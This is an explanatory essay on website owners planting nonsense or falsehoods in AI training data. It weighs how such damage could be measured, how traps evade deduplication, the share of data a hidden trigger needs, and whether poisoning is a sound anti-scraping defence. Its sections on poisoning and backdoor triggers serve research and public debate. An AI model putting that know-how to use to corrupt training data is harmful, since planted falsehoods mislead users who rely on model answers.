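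The most convincing evidence that a model learned a planted claim in training would combine several of these checks. The claim would contain a unique marker and have been published before the model's training cutoff. The model would repeat it without access to any search tool or index, while an earlier model, trained only on data from before the page appeared, would not. None of the published accounts of these cases includes such a test. If a false claim met all these conditions in a finished chatbot, that would be durable corruption, though possibly a very small case of it.

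## Why is damage to a model so hard to measure?

The damage from planted text is the difference between the model a company trained and the one it would have got from the same corpus without that text. This difference is hard to measure because the second model doesn't exist. Companies have little reason to train it, since a large pretraining run costs far too much to repeat just to see what some bad pages did.

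Outsiders can't train it either, because they have neither the training data nor the pipeline that produced it. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which documents models that anyone can download, describes their pretraining data as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. Many different datasets would fit that description. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have become more reluctant to disclose their training data, partly because of copyright lawsuits.

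Comparing a new model with the company's previous one doesn't help much, because the company will have changed the data, the design and the fine-tuning as well. Individual mistakes don't help much either. If a chatbot misuses an obscure programming function, it may have learned the mistake from Poison Fountain or from a careless programmer, or it may have guessed. To find out, we would need to see whether the same model trained without the poisoned data, which we don't have, makes the same mistake.

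### How many questions would it take?

Suppose that somebody did have both models, and tested each on 1,000 different questions of equal difficulty. Both models answer about 80 percent correctly. Chance affects each score, because another set of questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

- for one model: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points
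- for the difference between two models: √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 points

If the models are equally good, the gap between their scores will exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, only one time in 20, so researchers usually treat a larger gap as real. If planted text made a model 2 points worse, they would often miss the damage.

The required number of questions rises with the square of the precision. For a gap of 0.1 point to stand out, the test needs

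n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.001)² ≈ 1.2 million questions

Even then, the test would detect a true gap of 0.1 point only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 2.5 million questions.

Giving both models the same questions helps considerably. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only those they split on, where one is right and the other wrong, affect the comparison. If the models split on a share d of the n questions, the standard error of a small difference is roughly √(d/n). Two models whose mistakes were unrelated would split on 32 percent of the questions, which gives the same standard error as before. Models trained on almost the same corpus should split less often.

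| Questions only one model gets right | Gap that stands out with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a 0.1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3.5 points | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 2.0 points | 380,000 |
| 2% | 0.9 points | 77,000 |

These figures concern damage to a model's average score. Damage to a narrow topic is much easier to detect if the tester knows which topic to test. If planted text lowered a model's accuracy on one rare disease from 80 to 60 percent, about 40 questions on that disease would be enough to reveal the problem. But if only one in 1,000 questions on a general test concerned the disease, the average score would fall by just 0.02 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 31 million unpaired questions.

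Testing every subject separately also produces false alarms. At the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance, comparing two models on 1,000 subjects would produce about 50 false alarms even if the models were equally good at all of them. The tester would then have to retest the flagged subjects with new questions. Hidden triggers are even harder to find this way, because an ordinary test never contains the trigger.

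### Training the same model twice

Training a model twice on the same corpus produces two slightly different models if the random starting numbers or the order of the documents differ. This variation alone could explain a gap in test scores between a clean model and a poisoned one, and asking more test questions can't remove it.

Suppose that identical runs typically differ from their average by 0.3 points on a test, which is an invented but fairly modest figure. To make a 0.1-point effect of planted text stand out, researchers would need

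k = 2 × (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.1)² ≈ 70

runs with the planted text and another 70 without it, however many questions they asked each model.

Training even a small model takes a lot of computing. Meeus and colleagues worked with a team that trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, using 240 graphics processors for 17 days, or about 98,000 processor hours. Repeating the run 140 times on the same machines would take six and a half years.

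Loss is a more precise measure than test scores because every token in the test text provides information, but it also varies from run to run. In Guo and colleagues' small models, this variation was about 0.03 percent, while the estimated effect of 0.1 percent random noise was about 0.004 percent. If the variation is treated as a standard deviation, the same formula implies that detecting the effect would take about 430 runs with the noise and 430 without it.

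By contrast, Souly and colleagues needed only three runs for each combination in their 250-document experiment, where the effect of the trigger was enormous.

### Was the text in the training data?

Outsiders can try to answer the simpler question of whether a model trained on a particular text at all. The standard approach, membership inference, relies on models usually predicting a text slightly better if they have trained on it. But models also predict some texts well because those texts are easy to predict, so low prediction error on a text is, alone, weak evidence that the model trained on it.

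The strongest tests correct for this by training other models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested one such method on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They trained each comparison model on a random half of a large pool of web documents, so about half of the models were trained on any given document. For each document, they checked whether the tested model's loss fitted better with the losses of the models that had trained on it or with those of the models that hadn't.

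Researchers usually measure how well a test identifies training documents by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random training document than to a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 comparison models, normally using 128 for each test. With realistic training, in which a model reads each document once, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

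For one model, researchers examined the 1,000 documents that the test identified most confidently as training data. The test was correct for 713 of them, while random guessing would have been correct for about 500. When the researchers repeated the training in a different random order, the test's result could change for many individual documents.

Nobody outside a company can train 128 copies of its commercial model, so outsiders use weaker tests that need no comparison models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks* reports that these tests often do no better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared texts written before a model's training cutoff with texts written after it. A test can do well on that comparison by picking up differences in subject or style between older and newer texts, even if it can't detect whether the model was trained on them.

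*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several standard tests for whether a text was used in training had an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. When allowed to flag 10 percent of unused texts by mistake, the tests caught about 15 to 18 percent of the texts used in training. These results are for fine-tuned models, which should be easier to test because they were trained on the texts recently and the collections are small.

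Those error rates are even worse for a site owner than they look, because few planted pages reach a corpus. Suppose that a crawler collected 10,000 pages from a maze and 3 percent survived, as with the archived Nepenthes pages in FineWeb's pipeline. The better of these tests would flag

- 18 percent of the 300 surviving pages, or 54
- 10 percent of the 9,700 discarded pages, or 970

Only about 5 percent of the flagged pages would actually have been in the training data. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an average error rate doesn't guarantee that any single text was classified correctly, and proposes a method that controls the risk of false identifications.

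### Testing thousands of pages together

Many weak signals that a model trained on particular texts can add up to a strong one. A method called dataset inference combines several membership tests, applies them to a whole collection of texts, and compares the results with those for a second collection that the model can't have trained on. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), the result is a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference that large by chance. If the collections differ in some other way, such as subject or style, the method can produce a false positive.

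The owner of a maze is unusually well placed to avoid that error. The generator that filled the published pages can produce any number of further pages of exactly the same kind, which the owner can keep private as a comparison set. Most authors have no such set because they can't produce a second, equivalent body of work and leave it unpublished.

Measuring damage takes far more pages when few of them survive into the training data. If every published page had entered training, and the combined test had an AUC of 0.59, about 150 published and 150 private pages would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 3 percent entered training, the average difference between the two sets would be 3 percent as large. Detecting it would take about 170,000 pages in each set, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. A large maze could supply that many,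 but commercial chatbots don't generally provide the probabilities that most of these tests require. The AUC could also be much lower for a commercial model trained on each page only once, early in a very large pretraining run.

A more direct test gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it continues with the exact words, but this is also fallible. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of false positives and false negatives in such tests, cites earlier evidence that models can complete passages word for word without being explicitly trained on them. A chatbot with web access could also have retrieved the page.

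The training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 is public, so anyone can search it directly for a planted page or for the source of an odd claim in the model's answers. Researchers also use open models to check their methods for detecting training data, as in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026). They can't verify the results for a closed commercial model, so they don't know how often a method is wrong there.

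Proving that a text was in the training data would not prove that it did harm, as Graf and colleagues note about their own estimate for planted comments. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues also suggest this. The model was very unlikely to reproduce any of the 713 documents correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of extracting the text.

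### Text that can be traced can also be removed

Site owners can make their pages easier to trace by adding a marker. Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to catch people who copy their maps, and Meeus and colleagues adapted the idea to language models with markers they call copyright traps.

They generated unusual sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each one 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into a different public-domain book. The books went into the training data of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which read them twice. For comparison, they generated similar sequences and left them out of the training data. No method they tried could detect the sequences repeated 100 times. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times were detectable, with an AUC of 0.748, and strange sequences were easier to detect than ordinary ones.

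A trap that works therefore adds 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment contained. A site owner with a maze could instead put one copy on each of many pages. At a survival rate of 3 percent, about 33,000 pages would have to reach the pipeline for 1,000 copies to get through. Even then, with an AUC of 0.748, the owner would be far from certain about any one trap and would want to use several.

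Zhang and colleagues found that 98 percent of the responses they collected from Poison Fountain were unique. This variety gets the text past deduplication, but it also leaves no repeated phrase to look for in a finished model, so any damage the text caused would have no recognisable signature. A repeated marker would provide one, but the company training the model could also search for the marker and delete the text.

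The conflict depends on the kind of deduplication, because different kinds look for different things. FineWeb compares whole pages by their five-word sequences. Two 500-word pages that share only a 100-word marker would have 96 of their 896 distinct sequences in common, a similarity of about 0.11, and FineWeb would have about a one in four million chance of treating them as duplicates. A stricter method that searches for repeated passages inside different pages would find the marker.

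*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examines traps whose copies differ slightly from one another. Models can still memorise them, and methods that remove repeated passages miss them. But the paper concedes that an informed and motivated developer could find a way to remove traps. A trap works best while the developer has no reason to look for it, so publicising the tool that plants it is likely to make it less effective.

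### What faster progress rules out

Commercial models have improved faster, though we might expect them to have stopped improving if planted text had badly damaged them. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed loss as a common measure of progress on which companies could base safety limits.

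The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Between those two losses, the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 37 to 47 percent.

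Anthropic's models show a decline too, according to the company's own curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Tests of what finished models can do also show improvement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast but becoming harder to measure.

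This is good evidence against the idea that planted text has crippled the leading models. It is much weaker evidence against smaller effects, because the curve shows how fast loss fell and not how fast it would have fallen without planted text. Suppose that planted text had raised the loss of a model at 0.76 by 1 percent, or 0.0076. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would have made up the difference in

0.0076 / 0.156 ≈ 0.049 years, or about 18 days

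Nobody could see an 18-day delay in a graph of 13 models spread over four years, even though such a delay would be a large effect for planted text. In Ru and colleagues' small models, random tokens had to make up 20 percent of the training data to raise loss by about 1 percent.

Other changes could easily hide such an effect. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the acceleration mostly reflects two years of delayed research improvements coming together with larger training runs. If so, the curve is weak evidence about the quality of the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure in almost three years. That slow progress isn't a sign of poisoning either, because it began in 2023, long before Nepenthes and iocaine appeared.

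The result also depends on which text the model is tested on. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, which the models hadn't trained on. A model could predict that code well and still have learned a false claim about a rare disease. Testing on a single collection of text can therefore mislead. *Paloma* (2023) is a benchmark that measures how well models predict many kinds of text. Models trained only on Common Crawl data did poorly on some of them, and sometimes got worse at them as training continued.

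Mowshowitz also cautions that the collection of test code is small, that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, and that they cover only pretraining. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss doesn't measure success at tasks.

GPT-5.5's performance is no evidence about Poison Fountain, because the model's training data ended on December 1, 2025, at the start of the month in which the tool was released. Nepenthes and iocaine had been running for most of a year by then, so models from 2026 are a better test of those two tools.

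### What the companies could find out

AI companies are in a much better position to measure the damage than outsiders because they have the raw pages, a record of where each one came from, and the finished corpus. A company could look for planted pages and count how many of their tokens passed its filters. It could also train two small models, one with those pages and one without, and compare them.

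A company might notice severe damage without looking for it. According to Kaplan, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the company predicted a certain loss and the finished model did clearly worse, its engineers would investigate. That comparison wouldn't reveal damage to a few obscure subjects, and a shortfall could have many causes besides planted text.

None of the leading companies seems to have published a count of planted pages in its training data, or a comparison of models trained with and without them. Their silence is hard to interpret, because they would have reasons to stay silent whatever they had found:

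- **If they found damage**, an announcement would worry customers and encourage more people to plant text.
- **If they found none**, a convincing announcement would have to describe their filters and data. That would help the tools' developers to improve their text, and might help people who are suing over copyright.
- **If they haven't looked**, they have no result to publish.

Competition is another reason for secrecy, although companies sometimes decide to publish anyway. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Companies don't seem to be as concerned about planted text.

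The people who make and promote the tools have the opposite incentive, because a tool meant to deter scraping works better if AI companies believe it causes harm. A developer who wants more websites to join also has little to gain from a test that finds no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that 39.5 percent of the threads on Poison Fountain's forum contained claims that the tool works, and 16.3 percent contained scepticism. The people making those claims can't see a company's corpus either, so they may have little evidence beyond server logs.

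Opponents of AI are more doubtful than this suggests. Across the anti-AI forums in the study, 46.1 percent of the threads that announced a new tool of any kind, including tools for disguising images, contained some scepticism. But forum posts, whether sceptical or confident, don't measure damage to a model.

### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could settle the question by running these tools' real output through a real filtering pipeline, then training otherwise identical models with and without what remains. They have already done each step separately. Zhang and colleagues filtered real tool output, and Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text they had written themselves.

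The researchers would start with pages that a crawler had collected and mix them into raw web data before filtering, because deduplication depends on what else is in the collection. The pages that survived filtering would form the planted part of the corpus.

To test whether models learn specific errors, they could then randomly split the surviving Poison Fountain documents into two groups and train one model on each, keeping everything else identical, including the order of the other documents. Annotators would write questions about the errors in both groups before seeing any results. If each model repeated the errors from its own group more often than the other model did, the planted documents would be the only plausible cause of the difference.

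In this design, each model serves as the missing comparison for the other, so two runs provide two tests. The questions cover exactly the claims that the planted text could have changed, so researchers don't have to look for a tiny change in an average. If the models disagree on 10 percent of 2,000 such questions, a gap of about 1.4 percentage points between their scores would be detectable. Meeus and colleagues assigned traps to books at random for a similar reason. They could then be confident that a trap was detectable because of how many times it was repeated, not because of the kind of book it was in.

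Measuring general damage requires a third model, because the other two contain the same amount of planted text. This model would be trained on real technical documentation of the same length in place of the Poison Fountain documents. Any difference in general ability between it and the other two would then come from the errors, not from the style or subject of the documents. For Markov text, the replacement could be ordinary web pages. Another model, trained without the planted text or any replacement, would show whether Markov text does harm or merely wastes some training.

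At a realistic share of planted text, the effect on general ability would probably be too small to measure. Researchers could also test much larger shares, such as 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, and extrapolate down to realistic ones. If even 10 percent did no measurable harm, harm at 0.001 percent would be very unlikely. The method's weak point is that if 10 percent did clear harm, the estimate for small shares would depend on the shape of the curve relating harm to the share of planted text.

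Researchers would also have to repeat each run with several random seeds and test the models again after fine-tuning. The computing time would be manageable at a modest scale. Graf and colleagues' largest models were trained on about 52 billion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for the model of the same size with the copyright traps. On the same hardware, a 52-billion-token run should take roughly 1,700 processor hours, so about 58 of them would take as much computing time as the single longer run.

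A university could run this experiment with a public pipeline, but the result would apply directly only to small models and public filters. An AI company would have to repeat it with its own pipeline and larger models to find out what happens in a commercial model. The company could publish the difference between the models, the number of runs and the share of planted text that survived, without releasing its corpus or describing its filters. Outside auditors with temporary access could check the work, so readers would not have to take the company's word for it.

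## Is planting nonsense a good defence against scraping?

Planting nonsense can keep crawlers away from a site's real content, but it is a poor way to raise AI companies' costs, deter them or damage their models. Most owners who only want to withhold their content could block the crawlers instead, which does less harm to other people. Planting nonsense makes the most sense against a crawler that ignores the owner's rules and comes back in disguise after being blocked.

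### Withholding the real content

An owner who serves a crawler a decoy instead of an article has succeeded once the crawler takes it, but refusing the crawler has the same result. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) explains that a server can reject visitors by name or internet address and return an error message. The argument for a decoy is that the crawler's operator can tell from an error that the site has recognised the crawler, and blocked crawlers often return under another name. If the crawler receives a plausible page, its operator has less reason to change its disguise.

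This is a real advantage, but most decoys, like blocking, work only if the site can recognise the crawler. Iocaine serves garbage only to crawlers it recognises, so a crawler that looks exactly like a human reader gets the real page.

Automated visitors are also getting harder to recognise. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, can open a page in an ordinary browser session. Wang (2026), in *Out of Sight*, points out that this gets them past both robots.txt and blocking. Text meant to spoil training can't stop agents from using a page either, because they read it straight away and don't train on it.

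ShieldFont sends every visitor the same altered source code, so it doesn't need to recognise who is visiting. But other programs that read the source code, such as search engines and the screen readers that blind people use, would also get the decoy words unless the site supplies a clean copy for them.

### Who pays for the wasted traffic?

An endless website can waste a crawler's time, but its owner has to pay for a server that can handle the traffic. Silvers's website for an invented company produced 1.5 gigabits of text per second, before compression, at its peak of about 1,500 requests per second. Traffic attributed to Alibaba's Qwen overwhelmed the server at one point. A supporter donated Silvers's computing and network connection.

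We can roughly estimate the bill. A log entry in Silvers's slides shows a page of 23,392 bytes. If that is typical,

1 billion requests × 23,392 bytes ≈ 23 terabytes

Sending this much data would cost about $1,200 at an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte. A crawler's operator might pay nothing to receive it, because hosting companies often charge for outgoing but not incoming traffic. GPTBot's share, about 3.5 terabytes, would fit on one hard drive. The operator also has to run the crawler and process the pages, but these are small expenses for a company that trains large models.

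Nepenthes is cheaper to run because it deliberately responds slowly and so sends fewer pages. But waiting also uses few of the crawler's resources, since one program can keep thousands of connections open at once.

The comparison looks better for owners whose sites are already crawled heavily, because they pay for the traffic anyway. A page of ready-made gibberish can be cheaper to serve than a real page that requires a database search, so a maze might save the owner money even if it costs the AI company almost nothing.

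Planting nonsense could also attract more traffic than it diverts. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which makes its data public but had to block AI crawlers automatically because they slowed the site for human users. According to the paper, even well-behaved crawlers can disrupt a small organisation. A site owner with that problem has good reason not to give crawlers billions of new links to follow.

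### Deterrence needs visible damage

A company has a reason to respect an owner's wishes if ignoring them would cost more than the pages are worth. In simplified form, the condition is

expected harm from ignoring the rules − expected harm from obeying them > value of the pages

A company that can't detect any damage from planted text has little reason to expect much harm from it. Even if the company found a fault in a model, it would have to trace the fault to planted text in a corpus that also contains pages from millions of other websites, and then to its own decision to ignore certain robots.txt files.

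A tool is less suited to deterrence if it also serves planted text to crawlers that obey the rules, as Poison Fountain's central service does, because obeying then doesn't protect the company running the crawler. A maze that robots.txt places off limits is better suited, because only disobedient crawlers enter it.

The best argument for deterrence is that the pages are also worth very little. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick estimates that even the site's archive of 80,000 articles is probably not worth much to a company that trains on billions of documents. A company might therefore drop any site that causes trouble, even without proof of damage. That would satisfy an owner who wants to be left alone, but it wouldn't make the company ask other owners for permission.

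Evidence of misconduct may deter companies more effectively than damage to their models. In 2025 Cloudflare registered new web addresses, forbade all crawlers from visiting them, and then asked the AI search company Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity answered in detail, and Cloudflare publicly accused it of evading the ban. Masnick objects that fetching a page to answer a user's question is very different from collecting pages in bulk for training. Cloudflare and Masnick disagree about which rules should apply, but Cloudflare could at least connect Perplexity to a specific act.

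The canary tokens that Seiden and colleagues planted on their websites can show the same connection when a crawler hides its identity. An owner could use this evidence in a complaint or lawsuit, where a vague suspicion that some model has become worse would be of little use.

### How many people would have to join?

Of the possible aims, damaging a model depends most on other people taking part. When people who supply a company's data change it together to influence what its system learns, researchers call it algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues developed the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) and tested it on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform.

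The researchers trained a small language model to label résumés with skills such as web development. In some of the training résumés, they inserted an unusual dash every 20 words and changed the labels to a skill of their choice. The model learned to assign that skill to résumés with the dash, even when the altered résumés made up well under 0.5 percent of the dataset, or fewer than 125 documents. When the researchers could change only the text and not the labels, they needed to alter about 1 to 5 percent of the dataset, depending on the skill.

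The group succeeded with so few documents because its signal was rare. Suppose that a fraction ξ of ordinary documents already contains the signal, and the group wants it to work with probability S. For an ideal classifier, a sufficient share of altered documents is

share = ξ / (1 − S + ξ)

A group that wants a 90 percent success rate needs to control about 0.1 percent of the data if one document in 10,000 contains the signal, but may need half if one in ten does. People who want to make a model worse at ordinary writing or programming are much closer to the second case, because they have to compete with very common patterns.

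### The free-rider problem

Hardt and colleagues also considered why anyone would join. They adapted a model from the economist Mancur Olson, in which people can benefit from a group's work without helping. Let S now stand for the benefit that the group's success brings to a member, c for the cost of taking part, and γ for the fraction of the benefit that a person gets without taking part. A self-interested person joins if

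S − c > γS, which means S > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose each website owner gains 1 from complete success and loses 0.05 by taking part. The table shows how much success an owner would need to expect before joining.

| Benefit that outsiders get anyway (γ) | Success needed before joining pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 5.00, which is impossible |

If planted text forced AI companies to ask permission before scraping, owners who had planted nothing would benefit almost as much as those who had. That puts γ close to 100 percent, so a self-interested owner would leave the planting to others. Withholding content doesn't have this problem, because a decoy protects only the site that serves it, and the owner's benefit doesn't depend on how many others join.

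Poison Fountain's central service makes joining easier. People also join protests because they are angry or think protesting is right, which this model leaves out. Even so, data poisoning was rare among the actions against AI that Zhang and colleagues studied.

Participants also have to coordinate what they plant. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) found that a group twice as large as another could do worse if its data was four times as noisy. Poison Fountain's users plant text from the same source, but the errors in it vary too much for a model to learn a consistent pattern from them.

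Groups with a specific goal can see whether they are succeeding. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which the same song was added to many playlists that a music recommendation system trained on. One altered playlist made little difference, but many together made the system recommend the song more often. Fans could check this by looking at the recommendations.

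Website owners don't have a comparable check. According to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), people want assurance that a plan will work before they alter their data, because altering it may expose them to risk. The paper's theory implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. But the paper concerns platforms that learn from their own consumers, who can supply a large share of the data, while planted pages are a tiny share of a web corpus.

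The users of Nepenthes, iocaine and Poison Fountain also form separate groups with different aims. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) showed how each of several groups can estimate its influence while knowing only part of what the others are doing. They tested their method on systems that sort data into categories, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

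### Does poisoning train better filters?

Another objection is that planting text helps AI companies improve their filters. Each new version of a tool gives them examples for building a filter, which may also remove ordinary spam. Their data would then be cleaner than if nobody had attacked them. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, makes a related argument about image protections, which people apply one by one while the companies adapt to all of them.

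Filters cost money to develop and run, and strict ones discard good pages along with bad. A company might need better filters anyway, because so much text on the web is machine-written. Planted text probably speeds up their development a little, but it is hard to say whether the company or the people planting the text gain more.

The objection matters less to owners who only want to withhold their content, since they get what they want if a company learns to recognise a maze and drops the whole site from its corpus. The same filter thwarts owners who want to damage models.

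### Search engines and lost readers

A maze can trap crawlers that the owner wants, such as Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine. Googlebot visited Silvers's website millions of times. On an ordinary site, a search crawler might use up its limited visits on generated pages and miss new articles. A search engine could also classify the site as spam and rank it lower. An owner can try to exempt search crawlers by name, but anyone who copies the name also gets the real pages.

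Withdrawing from AI systems may have a downside too, although the evidence comes from blocking crawlers, not from planting text. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied newspapers that used robots.txt to forbid AI crawlers, which about 75 percent of the top publishers did at different times from mid-2023. They compared publishers that had blocked the crawlers with those that hadn't yet or never did, using data from before May 2024.

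Weekly visits to the newspapers fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking. A panel that recorded the browsing of American households showed a similar fall, though with more uncertainty, so the missing visits weren't just from bots. Zhao and Berman think the main reason is that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less often, so fewer people visited their sites directly.

Six weeks is a very short time for that. Changing a robots.txt file doesn't remove a newspaper's text from a model already trained on it, so the effect would have to come mostly through retrieval, which was less common then. Publishers may also have blocked crawlers when they were already expecting to lose readers. Still, an owner who depends on visitors should take the possibility seriously. Planted text could be worse than blocking in this respect, because a chatbot might attribute the nonsense to the site.

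### People who rely on the answers

If planted falsehoods work, they first harm people who believe a chatbot's answers, which is why TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. The harm can also occur before any training, because a search feature can repeat a false page within a day.

The planted text most likely to damage a model is also the most dangerous to its users. Gibberish is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a fluent falsehood about a medicine could. Such falsehoods have the best chance of influencing a model on obscure subjects, where users have few other pages to check.

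Supporters can fairly argue that AI companies are responsible for what they collect without permission and present to customers, but this doesn't help someone who follows bad advice or explain why the text has to be false. A true but irrelevant page withholds an article and wastes a crawler's time just as well, so making the page false benefits only an owner who wants to damage a model.

### Archives and open research

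Researchers may be more exposed to planted text than the companies it is aimed at. Historians and linguists can use Common Crawl too, and teams with little money often rely on public corpora as they are. People who make planted text can study the filters used to build those corpora, but not a large company's private filters. Nobody seems to have compared the damage to the two groups, but the companies clearly have more ways to avoid it.

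Owners can keep a maze out of Common Crawl by forbidding all crawlers in robots.txt, but that also keeps out their real pages. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on such restrictions, which found that more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 corpus became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

Masnick argues that closing off the web will concentrate power in the largest technology companies and make the internet less useful for everyone else. This objection applies to blocking crawlers and charging for access as much as to planting text. But an overloaded site may have no choice, because nobody can use it if crawlers knock it offline.

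### Civil disobedience and the law

Three academics at Monash University defend some data poisoning as a form of protest in Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), which first appeared in The Conversation. They compare it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. They argue that sabotage could be justified, even if it is illegal, if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who regarded civil disobedience as helping to keep a constitutional system stable.

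Rawls described civil disobedience more narrowly, as a public and non-violent breach of the law by people who accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks acted openly and was arrested. The creator of Nepenthes uses a pseudonym, and a hidden falsehood works best if nobody notices it. A site owner who announces a maze and forbids crawlers from entering it comes closer to Rawls's description.

The sugar-bowl comparison suggests that poisoning can harm third parties, because the guest drinks the salty coffee, not the hotel's owner. The Monash academics acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. A guest tastes the salt immediately, but someone who reads a false medical claim may never find out that it is false.

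Wilkowski doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. The growing quality of AI tools threatens creative workers, and small attacks don't reduce that quality. An effective attack, Wilkowski argues, would have to make AI useless in at least some applications, especially the most critical ones. But wrong answers in those critical applications would hurt people most. The civil-disobedience defence is therefore strongest for open, harmless mazes, which put little pressure on the companies.

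The legal position of people who plant text is unclear. According to Stuff, criminal penalties may apply under American or British laws on computer fraud and misuse, and interfering with a model would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. The EU's AI Act requires developers, not website owners, to take measures against data poisoning.

An owner's obvious defence is that they put text on their own website and the company's program copied it. Terms of service also generally bind only people who have agreed to them. But the owner's intention might matter. Someone who publicly says they want to damage AI systems could be in a weaker position than someone who wants to protect a server. No court seems to have settled the question.

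### What the alternatives achieve

| Defence | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Keeps out crawlers that the server recognises | May cost the site readers |
| Proof-of-work check | Stops simple crawlers and slows others | Delays human readers |
| True but irrelevant decoys | Withhold content without spreading falsehoods | The owner pays to serve them |
| Payment for crawling | Gives owners income | Most sites would earn very little |
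| Lawsuits | Can lead to compensation or a change in conduct | Slow and expensive |
| Shared opt-out | Tells several companies not to train on a site | Depends on their cooperation |

Blocking is by far the most widely used technical defence. More than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, when Cloudflare began blocking them by default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) attributes the blocking by customers mainly to how few visitors the crawlers send in return. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, while OpenAI's crawler collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

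Proof of work makes the visitor pay. Anubis, a well-known tool of this kind, gives each new visitor's browser a small calculation to do before it shows the page. In a typical design, the browser has to find a number that produces a checksum beginning with several zeros, and the only way is to keep guessing. If the checksum must begin with four zeros in base 16, this takes an average of

16⁴ = 65,536 guesses

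while the server needs only one calculation to check the answer. At a million guesses per second, a reader waits less than a tenth of a second.

The computing time is small for a large company, too. Solving a separate puzzle for each of a billion pages would take one processor about 760 days, so a thousand processors would finish in less than a day. The check works mainly against crawlers that can't run it at all. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* notes that Anubis's own documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods, such as fingerprinting, which identifies programs by technical details of their browser and connection. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) describes the result as an arms race in which blocked crawlers switch internet addresses or impersonate other visitors, and websites respond with more fingerprinting.

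Site owners can let AI companies copy their work for a fee instead of withholding it. Cloudflare offers a system that charges AI companies for each page they crawl, but Masnick expects it to pay almost every site very little. *Market Design for AI* (2026) points out that when creators' work is similar, each sale also gives the buyer part of what the other creators could sell. AI companies also prefer representative data, so the market weakens the incentives of highly original creators more than those of creators who follow common trends. The paper calls this an "originality penalty".

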